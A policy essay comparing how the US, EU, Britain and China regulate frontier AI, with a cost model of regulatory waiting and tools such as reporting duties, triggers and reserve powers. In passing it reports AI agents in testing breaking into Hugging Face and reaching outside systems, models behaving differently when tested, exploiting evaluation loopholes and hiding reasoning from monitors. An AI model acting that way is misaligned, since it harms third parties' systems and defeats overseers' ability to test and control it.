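All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It would also require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research and let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. Hashim and colleagues welcome the bills but think the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is the 18-month delay before most of its measures take effect.

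Hashim and colleagues also write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, companies already wait for the government's agreement before releasing a model, although the June order calls the arrangement voluntary. A company that depends on federal contracts and goodwill may find a request to wait hard to refuse.

The bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but Trump would still have to sign any bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

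### Europe's duties and delays

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no duties for developers of general-purpose models. Legislators wrote most of the Act's current duties for them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since 2 August 2025, these developers have had to document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Commission has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

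The delays concern a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses. Its duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Paech reports that legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the toughest duties, some of them until 2028.

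Paech cites the exemption for systems already in use when the duties begin as an example of how delay entrenches an industry's practices. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system shortly before the deadline can keep using it under the old rules unless it significantly changes the design. Each extra month of delay therefore exempts more systems, and companies have a reason to install them before the deadline. The delay matters less for frontier developers, whose own duties are already in force, than for the companies that build products on their models.

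### Britain's missing bill and China's missing general law

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the promise that July but has not published a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026 (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue as chair of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham indicated that a British bill should come after agreement on international principles.

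That order makes the bill depend on governments with little reason to hurry. Britain's regulators have begun to plan for a long wait. In June 2026 Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, said that legislation "will never keep up" and that his agency might act first. PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026) quotes him on "buy now, pay later" lenders, which took around six years to come under the agency's supervision. The agency can adapt its rules for banks that use AI, but it has no authority over AI companies that offer no financial services.

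China has moved faster on AI services. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and require a security assessment and registration for public services that can influence opinion. They do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. In the final text, officials softened the April 2023 draft and promised "inclusive and prudent" supervision, the phrase they had used for platform companies. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

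The State Council put a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. On 3 November 2026 the state planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). It gave no date. China's record with Ant suggests that such signals should be taken seriously, because the central bank had drafted stricter rules for years before the government suddenly imposed them.

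### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases of models reaching systems outside their tests.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded that month by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (Office of Rep. Lieu) describes a Congress still divided on how aggressively to regulate. On 16 September, ARI and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking the Senate for binding standards (ARI 2026). Two weeks later, the accord's signatories agreed to ensure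 that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects that wording with the three companies' disclosures.

Work on federal rules had begun before the break-in. Obernolte and Trahan had published their first draft, which included audits and safety frameworks, in June, and the July bill developed from it. As with Europe's data protection law, officials had a text ready when a scandal gave them support. The main effect of the break-in was probably to change which powers seemed acceptable. The June draft relied mainly on disclosure, while all three leading proposals in December would let the government block a model.

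### Signs of lock-in

The AI industry is acquiring the features that made older industries hard to regulate. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised about $81 billion, the largest initial share sale on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading. China stopped Ant's share sale before the public could trade, but an American official who proposes a rule that would slow Anthropic's growth must now expect complaints from its shareholders, who may include ordinary savers.

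Debt adds to the pressure to defer rules. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that it could spread stress through the financial system. Lenders expect AI revenue to repay the bonds, so a strict rule could hurt banks and pension funds as well as AI companies. Fear of causing failures also kept Chinese officials from enforcing their lending rules between 2016 and 2018.

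Companies and investors are also spending on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favours more regulation. AI money is therefore divided, unlike the crypto industry's, nearly all of which backed one side. Hashim and colleagues, who write the newsletter Transformer, expect far more AI money in the 2028 campaign than in the 2026 midterms.

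More than a billion people use AI. Many rely on it for work and might object to a rule that took away a popular model. The ride-hailing and Chinese platform cases showed that user support protects companies mainly where users can vote on the rules. AI companies could put a measure on California's ballot, as Uber did, but there are no federal ballot measures.

This shows that lock-in is possible. Evidence that it has happened would be officials wanting a rule they could no longer impose, and that evidence is mixed. California's 2024 bill and New York's original RAISE Act both lost their strongest provisions after heavy industry opposition. In New York, the legislature wanted the ban on releasing risky models and did not get it. But the governor in each state could have approved a stronger law and preferred a weaker one, so the industry's size did not make the stronger rules impossible. The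 cut from 90 to 30 days of early access in the June 2026 order is harder to interpret, since the administration may never have wanted the longer period.

Companies are trying to influence federal law as well. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Within days, Anthropic responded to public criticism by saying it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

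The federal proposals have become stronger as the industry has grown, which is the opposite of what lock-in predicts. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a ban on state AI laws was also a clear defeat for the companies that had supported the ban. However, legislators risk little by proposing a bill, so a vote on one of the bills that would let the government block models would be a better test.

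### What governments have learned

California is the best-documented case of learning. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill, commissioned a study, and signed a different law that followed many of the study's recommendations. This meets the test for regulatory learning, though the state could have learned much of this earlier, because the study drew largely on existing research and the history of other industries. The new law also provides for further learning. From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of reported incidents, and a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

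The definition of an incident may need such an update. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally cover only incidents that cause actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so a similar attack might not have to be reported unless the agents also deceived the company testing them. The June federal draft would have dropped the requirement of actual harm, but it left out deception. If California or Congress closes both gaps and cites the 2026 incidents, it will have learned in the way New York's taxi regulator did.

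Outside evaluators now have much better access than they had in 2023. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to its employees' (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, including METR, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

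Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. But bank examiners work for the government and can order changes, while METR depends on continued permission and can only publish its findings. Its reports have not yet led to any change in binding rules. The SAFE AI Act would bring the arrangement closer to bank supervision by putting government evaluators inside companies.

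Government testing has had a similar problem. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor, but Britain has no bill that would let it act on the finding. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, and a bill described by the office of Rep. Whitesides would require it to track how well AI systems can develop their successors. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help build tools for pacing such work.

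Officials keep most of what they learn from early access to models secret. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, because Congress was writing rules without it. Secrecy is reasonable for tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but less so for the review procedure. It also hides whether a review ever delayed or changed a release.

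The Kill Switch Act would address part of this gap. According to *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, it would require incident reports and make companies preserve forensic records so that investigators could examine failures. Without this requirement, companies can choose which records to keep.

### Lawsuits, inquiries and the power to block models

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The FTC had confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an inquiry it began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency was investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and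 OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

Both actions rely on existing general law, and both companies are still operating and releasing models, so neither action is a crackdown. The lawsuit began four months after the incident, while China removed Didi's app from stores four days after its share listing. The SEC's campaign against crypto exchanges is a closer parallel. The agency used old laws against a few companies without writing rules that the others could follow. Lawsuits over AI could take as long to settle what companies must do, and new officials could drop them, as the SEC's new leaders did with the crypto cases.

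The main reason to expect something more abrupt is the powers in the pending bills. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model, but most of its other measures would wait 18 months. During that time the government could stop a release before publishing standards for what is acceptable. Supporters can reasonably answer that an emergency may arise before the standards are ready. Congress could reduce the risk to companies by stating the grounds for a halt in the law, limiting its length and allowing a quick appeal to a court, protections that Ant's investors did not have.

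## Whether the lessons carry over to frontier AI

Defenders of waiting on AI can borrow an argument from finance. In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) starts from the idea of a real option. This is a company's right to invest later without any obligation to do so. An oil company that leases a field can watch the oil price before it pays for a rig, and being able to wait makes the lease worth more. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option. They can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more, so a new rule must do enough good to make up for the flexibility they lose by adopting it.

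A government that passes no AI law can still use existing law. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and also points to powers over consumer protection and product recalls. He answers critics who think the risks are too great to wait by saying that these tools are already strong, and that federal law, not hurried state laws, should address speculative risks. For existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, he thinks detection matters more than prevention. This last answer is the weakest, because detecting a risk helps only if someone has the power to act on it.

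The oil company's lease also fixes when its option ends, but a regulator can lose its option to act without noticing, as the SEC did with money market funds. The value of waiting depends on what officials learn in the meantime and whether they can still act on it.

### When waiting pays

A simple model makes those conditions exact. Let p be the chance that a new technology will cause serious harm. If the government acts now, it prevents the harm, but society bears C, the cost of compliance plus the loss of any useful products that the rule blocks. If the government waits, society loses nothing unless the technology turns out to be harmful. In that case, there is a chance q that officials learn of the harm and respond in time. If they do, society bears D, the damage during the wait, plus L, the cost of a late rule, which is high because companies must rebuild products that people already use.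 Otherwise, society bears T, the total damage.

The expected cost of waiting is p[q(D + L) + (1 − q)T], and waiting is better when this is less than C.

Suppose, with invented numbers in billions of dollars, that p is 0.2, C is 10, D is 15, L is 20 and T is 100. If officials are certain to learn in time, harm costs 15 + 20 = 35. With a 0.2 chance of harm, waiting costs 7 on average, less than the 10 for acting now. If officials have only an even chance of learning in time, harm costs 35 or 100 with equal probability, which averages 67.5, so waiting costs 13.5 on average, more than acting now. The two choices cost the same when q, the chance of learning in time, is about 0.77.

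| Choice | q | D | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | – | – | 10 |
| Wait, certain to learn in time | 1 | 15 | 7 |
| Wait, even chance of learning in time | 0.5 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Wait, certain to learn in time, but with heavy early damage | 1 | 60 | 16 |
| Spend 1 on reporting duties, then wait | 0.9 | 15 | 9.3 |

In the last row, the government makes companies report what they see, which raises q from 0.5 to 0.9. Waiting then costs 8.3, plus 1 for the reports. This is better than acting now and much better than waiting without reports. On these numbers, the reports are worth requiring if they cost less than 1.7.

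When China's regulators waited on peer-to-peer lending, q was low because two or three officials were watching thousands of platforms. Lock-in also lowers q, because discovering a harm doesn't help a government that can no longer pass a rule to address it.

The result is very sensitive to T. If the chance of serious harm is 2 per cent and q is 0.9, the expected loss from waiting is about 0.8 when T is 100, which is clearly better than acting. When T is 5,000, the expected loss is about 10.6, which is slightly worse than acting. Two people can therefore agree on how well regulators learn and how much rules cost, yet disagree about waiting because only one thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. None of the earlier industries gives an estimate of T for AI.

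The model's most doubtful assumption is that an early rule works. If officials know so little that their rule has a one-in-four chance of missing the real danger and allowing the full damage, acting now costs 10 + 0.2 × 0.25 × 100 = 15, which is worse than waiting with an even chance of learning. A badly designed rule may also stay in force for decades and get in the way of a better one. These risks are the best reason for caution about early regulation, especially when the rules are detailed.

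The model also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so a company's profit can cancel out a bystander's injury. It treats waiting as a single decision, although a government can choose to wait again every year, and each extra year may seem to do little harm. It also sets q and D separately, when in practice they often rise together because wider use of a product teaches officials more about it but also exposes more people to its dangers.

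Economists have reached different answers about how fast society should adopt AI while its harms are uncertain. Gans (2024) finds that when society learns about AI's harms mainly by using it, faster adoption is generally better because the harms come to light sooner, especially if people can reverse the adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. These are theoretical results, and which one fits AI depends on how people learn about its dangers and whether they can undo the damage.

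### Speed of change

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, that legislation usually takes years, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, that length would grow 32-fold during the SAFE AI Act's planned 18-month delay.

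Some earlier industries, such as Chinese peer-to-peer lending, also grew quickly, but their products changed much less than their scale. A guaranteed loan was dangerous for the same reasons in 2018 as in 2013, so what officials had learned from the earlier loans still applied. Evidence about an AI model goes out of date faster, because a test showing that this year's model cannot do something dangerous is weak evidence about next year's. For AI, q depends on how quickly officials can collect new evidence as well as on how much they have.

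### Reversibility

When a developer runs a frontier AI model on its own computers, the model is easier to withdraw than many earlier technologies because the developer can change it, restrict access or switch it off for every customer at once. A city that wanted fewer cars had to rebuild its roads, and a Chinese lender that closed still owed its savers money. Companies and governments have already limited access to some models. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, then launched it publicly on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

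Open-weight models are harder to regulate after release. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded, so a government that wants to prevent a particular danger has to act before publication. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove these models' safeguards more easily and run the models where nobody monitors misuse. But publication also has large benefits, particularly for researchers and companies with little money.

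Open-weight models cannot be recalled once they are released. The same is true of Bitcoin's software, but Japan still protected customers by licensing the exchanges. A government could similarly regulate the companies that host open-weight models for others. This would not reach people with enough computing power to run a model themselves, who may include the most dangerous users.

Hosted models may also become harder to withdraw as businesses build their work around them. A regulator could still switch one off, but doing so might cut hospitals, banks and schools off from services that depend on it. Restricting cars became more disruptive in much the same way.

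### Who bears the losses

In most of the earlier cases, the people who lost money or were put at risk had chosen to use the product. Savers lent to Chinese platforms, traders left coins on FTX, and space tourists sign a consent form. Ride-hailing also affected other road users, and those effects were the hardest to measure.

Many AI harms fall on people who never used the system. A person can use AI to make sexual images of someone without their consent, and an attacker can use a model against a company that is not the developer's customer. Most people do not use generative AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by researchers from many countries, cites an estimate of 6.8 billion non-users. Non-users have little influence over developers because they are not customers who could leave.

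Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains why companies have weaker incentives to prevent accidents that hurt outsiders. A company whose product injures its buyers faces lawsuits and may also lose customers, but one that hurts outsiders faces mainly lawsuits, and it can't pay more in damages than it owns. A developer with $50 billion that risks causing $500 billion of damage therefore has a financial reason to worry about only the first $50 billion. Competition for market share makes the problem worse, as does rivals' ability to use a company's safety research without paying for it.

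Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic losses, ideally from a specialised insurer that the major developers own together. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the developers because its own money would be at stake. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. Critics reply that insurers have often priced new risks badly, and nobody has the loss records needed to price an AI catastrophe.

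Harm to outsiders makes D and T easy for companies to ignore. It may also lower q, because victims may not know that AI was involved. Chinese savers knew which platform owed them money, but the victim of an AI-assisted fraud may not know which model the criminal used.

### Number of firms

The clearest reason frontier AI is easier to govern is that it has few developers. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if this continues. They also report that about 65 per cent of notable models in 2024 came from the United States and 24 per cent from China.

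Chinese banking officials had to supervise thousands of lending platforms, but an AI regulator with a hundred specialists could assign a team to every leading developer. New York's taxi regulator similarly had only a handful of companies to collect trip records from. The leading AI developers can also afford reporting duties that would ruin a small lender.

But a market with few firms is not always easy to regulate. Uber and Lyft dominated American ride-hailing, which helped them coordinate against California's law on drivers' employment status. A fault in one widely used model could also affect many products at once, which makes a regulator more reluctant to suspend the model.

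The number of developers may not stay small. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that many more companies could produce frontier models if progress depended less on enormous training runs. A regime designed for six companies might then fail to cover new ones.

### What outsiders can observe

Developers rarely disclose their training data, and the cost of training stops independent scientists from repeating the work. Developers also often have internal models that are more capable than anything they sell. These models are a particular problem for a government that waits to see how the public uses AI. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved agents that OpenAI was testing, not a product that people had bought.

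Tests of the models themselves could miss dangerous abilities because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to Bengio and colleagues. Uber deliberately used its Greyball software to hide cars from officials, but a model may behave better under inspection without anyone at the developer intending it.

Bengio and colleagues also describe a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models made errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the original models, but scored about the same on standard tests. Some harms appear only in use, which supports Gans's case for learning by doing.

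Inspectors can run the same AI model thousands of times before the public uses it, changing one condition at a time, which they could not do with a lending platform or a taxi service.

### Rivalry between states

In the earlier cases, financial centres competed for start-ups, but governments rarely thought national power was at stake. China could close its lending platforms without giving a foreign rival an advantage over it. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, according to Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026). A government that believes this will count the danger of falling behind as part of C.

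Rivalry also reduces what a national rule can achieve. If one country restrains its developers and another does not, the first bears the burden of the rule and may still suffer the harm. This is a good reason to seek international agreement, but it does not justify postponing every domestic rule. Requiring developers to report incidents slows them very little, and the reports help their own government learn about dangers it would face in any case. Strategic rivalry also gives governments a motive to look inside AI companies that they did not have with ride-hailing companies.

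### The evidence dilemma and the main positions

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to serious damage. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend particular policies.

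The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's, but Collingridge was equally concerned with whether governments keep the power to act. The history of waiting shows both problems, and better research solves only the lack of evidence. Even if scientists found perfect evidence tomorrow, a government might no longer be able to act on it because of the industry's size or political support.

People who think there is more time usually distinguish what AI can do from how fast it changes society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, so it could still transform the economy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace at which people and organisations change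 will limit its effects more than its abilities will. For instance, a new drug still needs clinical trials, however quickly a computer designs it.

Kapoor and colleagues still want serious institutional reform, and they call resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that controlling the models can be enough. They accept that slowing change can provide useful time, but object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars despite evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

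Kapoor and colleagues have good reason to expect a fairly high q in the model for harms that come with gradual adoption, such as job losses or biased hiring, because officials have time to see those harms develop. Their argument is weaker for harms that need no adoption, such as a cyberattack by an agent still in testing. They would answer that stronger defences protect against such attacks whoever launches them. That is true, but institutions also need years to build those defences.

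Caputo worried instead that governments would write a passing technical assumption into law. In early 2025 most frontier AI rules relied on the amount of computation used in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text from huge amounts of data. Caputo thought pretraining was yielding less progress and companies were turning to techniques that use more computation when a model answers a question. Thresholds such as the European Union's 10²⁵ operations might therefore miss dangerous models. Caputo proposed more transparency, monitoring of other inputs and better-equipped regulators.

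Part of Caputo's forecast is now out of date. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) uses OpenAI's data to calculate that errors in predicting text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard formulas relating performance to scale would have suggested a slowdown. Pretraining has therefore not stalled. But computation alone is now a poorer guide to what a model can do, so Caputo's advice about thresholds still holds.

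Advocates of early binding regulation have an answer to this concern. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments begin with broad legal duties and add detail later. A principle might require that frontier systems be safe and secure, whereas a rule would prescribe a particular test. Because the principle does not mention a technique, it still applies when the technique changes. Regulators and outside experts would closely supervise how developers met the principles, and governments would urgently hire and train staff.

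Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this advice and would favour more specific rules if these proved wrong. They assume, for example, that developers know best how to invent safety measures but have incentives that differ from the public interest, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The last assumption is reasonable for the largest companies but doubtful for small ones. A vague duty also works badly for an agency with weak staff, which must either accept whatever companies tell it or make unpredictable decisions.

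The 2023 public call for a pause on giant AI experiments shows how hard it is to judge such advice afterwards. In *Technology Speed Limits* (June 2026), the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the call seemed premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developing them had taught people a great deal. The Hugging Face break-in happened the next month. Neither the break-in nor the three years without significant harm before it proves whether the pause was right, because harm in the model is a matter of probability and a government can avoid it by luck.

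### Reporting duties

Reporting duties are the least burdensome way to raise q, and people who disagree about other rules often support them. The Singapore Consensus asks governments for transparency and reporting systems that would generate evidence from frontier developers. Useful reports would cover both internal and released models, include near misses, and describe developers' unpublished tests.

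Reports can reveal trade secrets or help attackers, as companies object, but a regulator can receive the full report and publish a version with the sensitive parts removed. California's experience with ride-hailing data shows the danger of making everything confidential. A law could end secrecy on a set date unless the company justifies an extension.

A more serious objection is that honest reporting exposes a company to lawsuits, so staff may avoid writing things down. Congress could protect reports filed promptly from use as evidence of fault while leaving companies liable for the harm itself. Reports are also useless unless someone reads them, so the model's figure of 1 for reporting duties has to cover analysts' salaries.

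### Triggers fixed in advance

An if-then rule states in advance what will happen if a condition is met. For example, if a developer cannot rule out that its model would help a novice make a biological weapon, it must restrict access until an outside evaluator approves its safeguards. Such a rule lets the government postpone the restriction until there is a reason for it, without then having to start the political argument from scratch.

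AI companies already set voluntary triggers for action. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, although the frameworks differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set and the actions that follow. Several developers added safeguards that year without waiting for an attack, because their tests could not rule out that their models could help with weapons. But a company that writes its own trigger can also change it or decide whether it has been reached.

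American spaceflight shows how a trigger can fail. Only one accident met the legal condition for an early rule, and no early rule followed. For AI, a trigger that waits for deaths would give up most of the benefit of planning ahead.

The main objection to triggers based on a model's abilities is that tests are unreliable, especially if models detect that they are being tested. Regulators can reduce this problem by using several signals, such as outside tests, incident reports and evidence from real use, and by putting the burden of proof on the developer. This will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but that mistake is easier to correct than allowing the release of a dangerous one, since a company can release a model later but cannot recall published weights.

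Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by about six weeks, to January (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*). It also proposed a trigger of its own, asking Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve future ones. A legal wait would bind Anthropic's rivals too, so the company has a commercial interest in it as well as a safety argument.

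A fixed wait has a further drawback, because nobody knows how much safety research will achieve in 90 days. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses the trade-off between fixed waits and ceilings on risk. A fixed wait makes the delay predictable but not the danger that remains at the end, while a ceiling limits the danger but leaves companies unsure how long they will have to wait.

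Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest a limit on speed instead. Regulators would cap how far a company could scale up a technology in each period and adjust the cap as they learned more. In their model, the company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that an adjustable cap gives the best worst-case result, and that regulators would still have reason to keep to it later. A company that goes slower than the cap does no damage by doing so, because going slower preserves the chance to stop if bad news arrives. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), compares such rules to regulatory sandboxes, where a regulator can raise the limit on customers as a test succeeds.

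Deciding what to cap is difficult in practice. Computation is easy to count, but it is an increasingly misleading measure. Abilities matter more but are hard to measure. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it.

### Reserve powers

A reserve power lets a government act quickly in an emergency that its ordinary rules do not cover. Japan's order to FTX Japan is the best precedent, and it was possible only because the regulator already supervised the firm. An AI regulator would similarly need, before an emergency, regular contact with developers and the technical knowledge to order a restriction that works.

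People who object to such powers reasonably fear that officials will use them to punish critics, favour friendly companies or stage a crackdown like China's. But refusing to pass a law does not remove the power. The US government had directed Anthropic to restrict two models over their hacking abilities before it asked OpenAI to limit its preview, as Hiscott and colleagues report. A company that receives an informal request from an administration it depends on has no published standard to consult and no order to challenge in court. A statute with clear limits and a right of appeal could therefore restrain officials more than the present arrangement.

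A reserve power could also make a government too comfortable with waiting, as China's ability to close its lending platforms did. Governments should therefore treat such a power as a way to reduce T, not as a substitute for raising q.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date can end a rule or a period of forbearance, but a date alone does little, as the repeated extensions of the bans on internet taxes and on safety rules for spaceflight passengers show. A basic rule that takes effect automatically when the wait ends, like the one Congress could adopt for spaceflight, would work better. Companies might still win an extension, but they would have to argue publicly that the basic rule is wrong.

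Expiry dates on rules address the opposite problem, of early mistakes that last for decades. A threshold based on computation could lapse after two years unless the regulator showed that the threshold still identified the most dangerous models. The objection is that companies cannot plan if the law keeps changing. Gans cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it emerged that product liability might be extended. But companies can plan more easily for a review on a known date than for an open-ended threat of new legislation.

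A divided legislature might also let a good safety rule lapse by accident. Congress could avoid this by making broad duties like those Schuett and colleagues propose permanent, and putting expiry dates only on the technical details. If legislators then failed to agree on a new threshold, developers would still have a legal duty to keep their models safe, and the regulator could enforce it.
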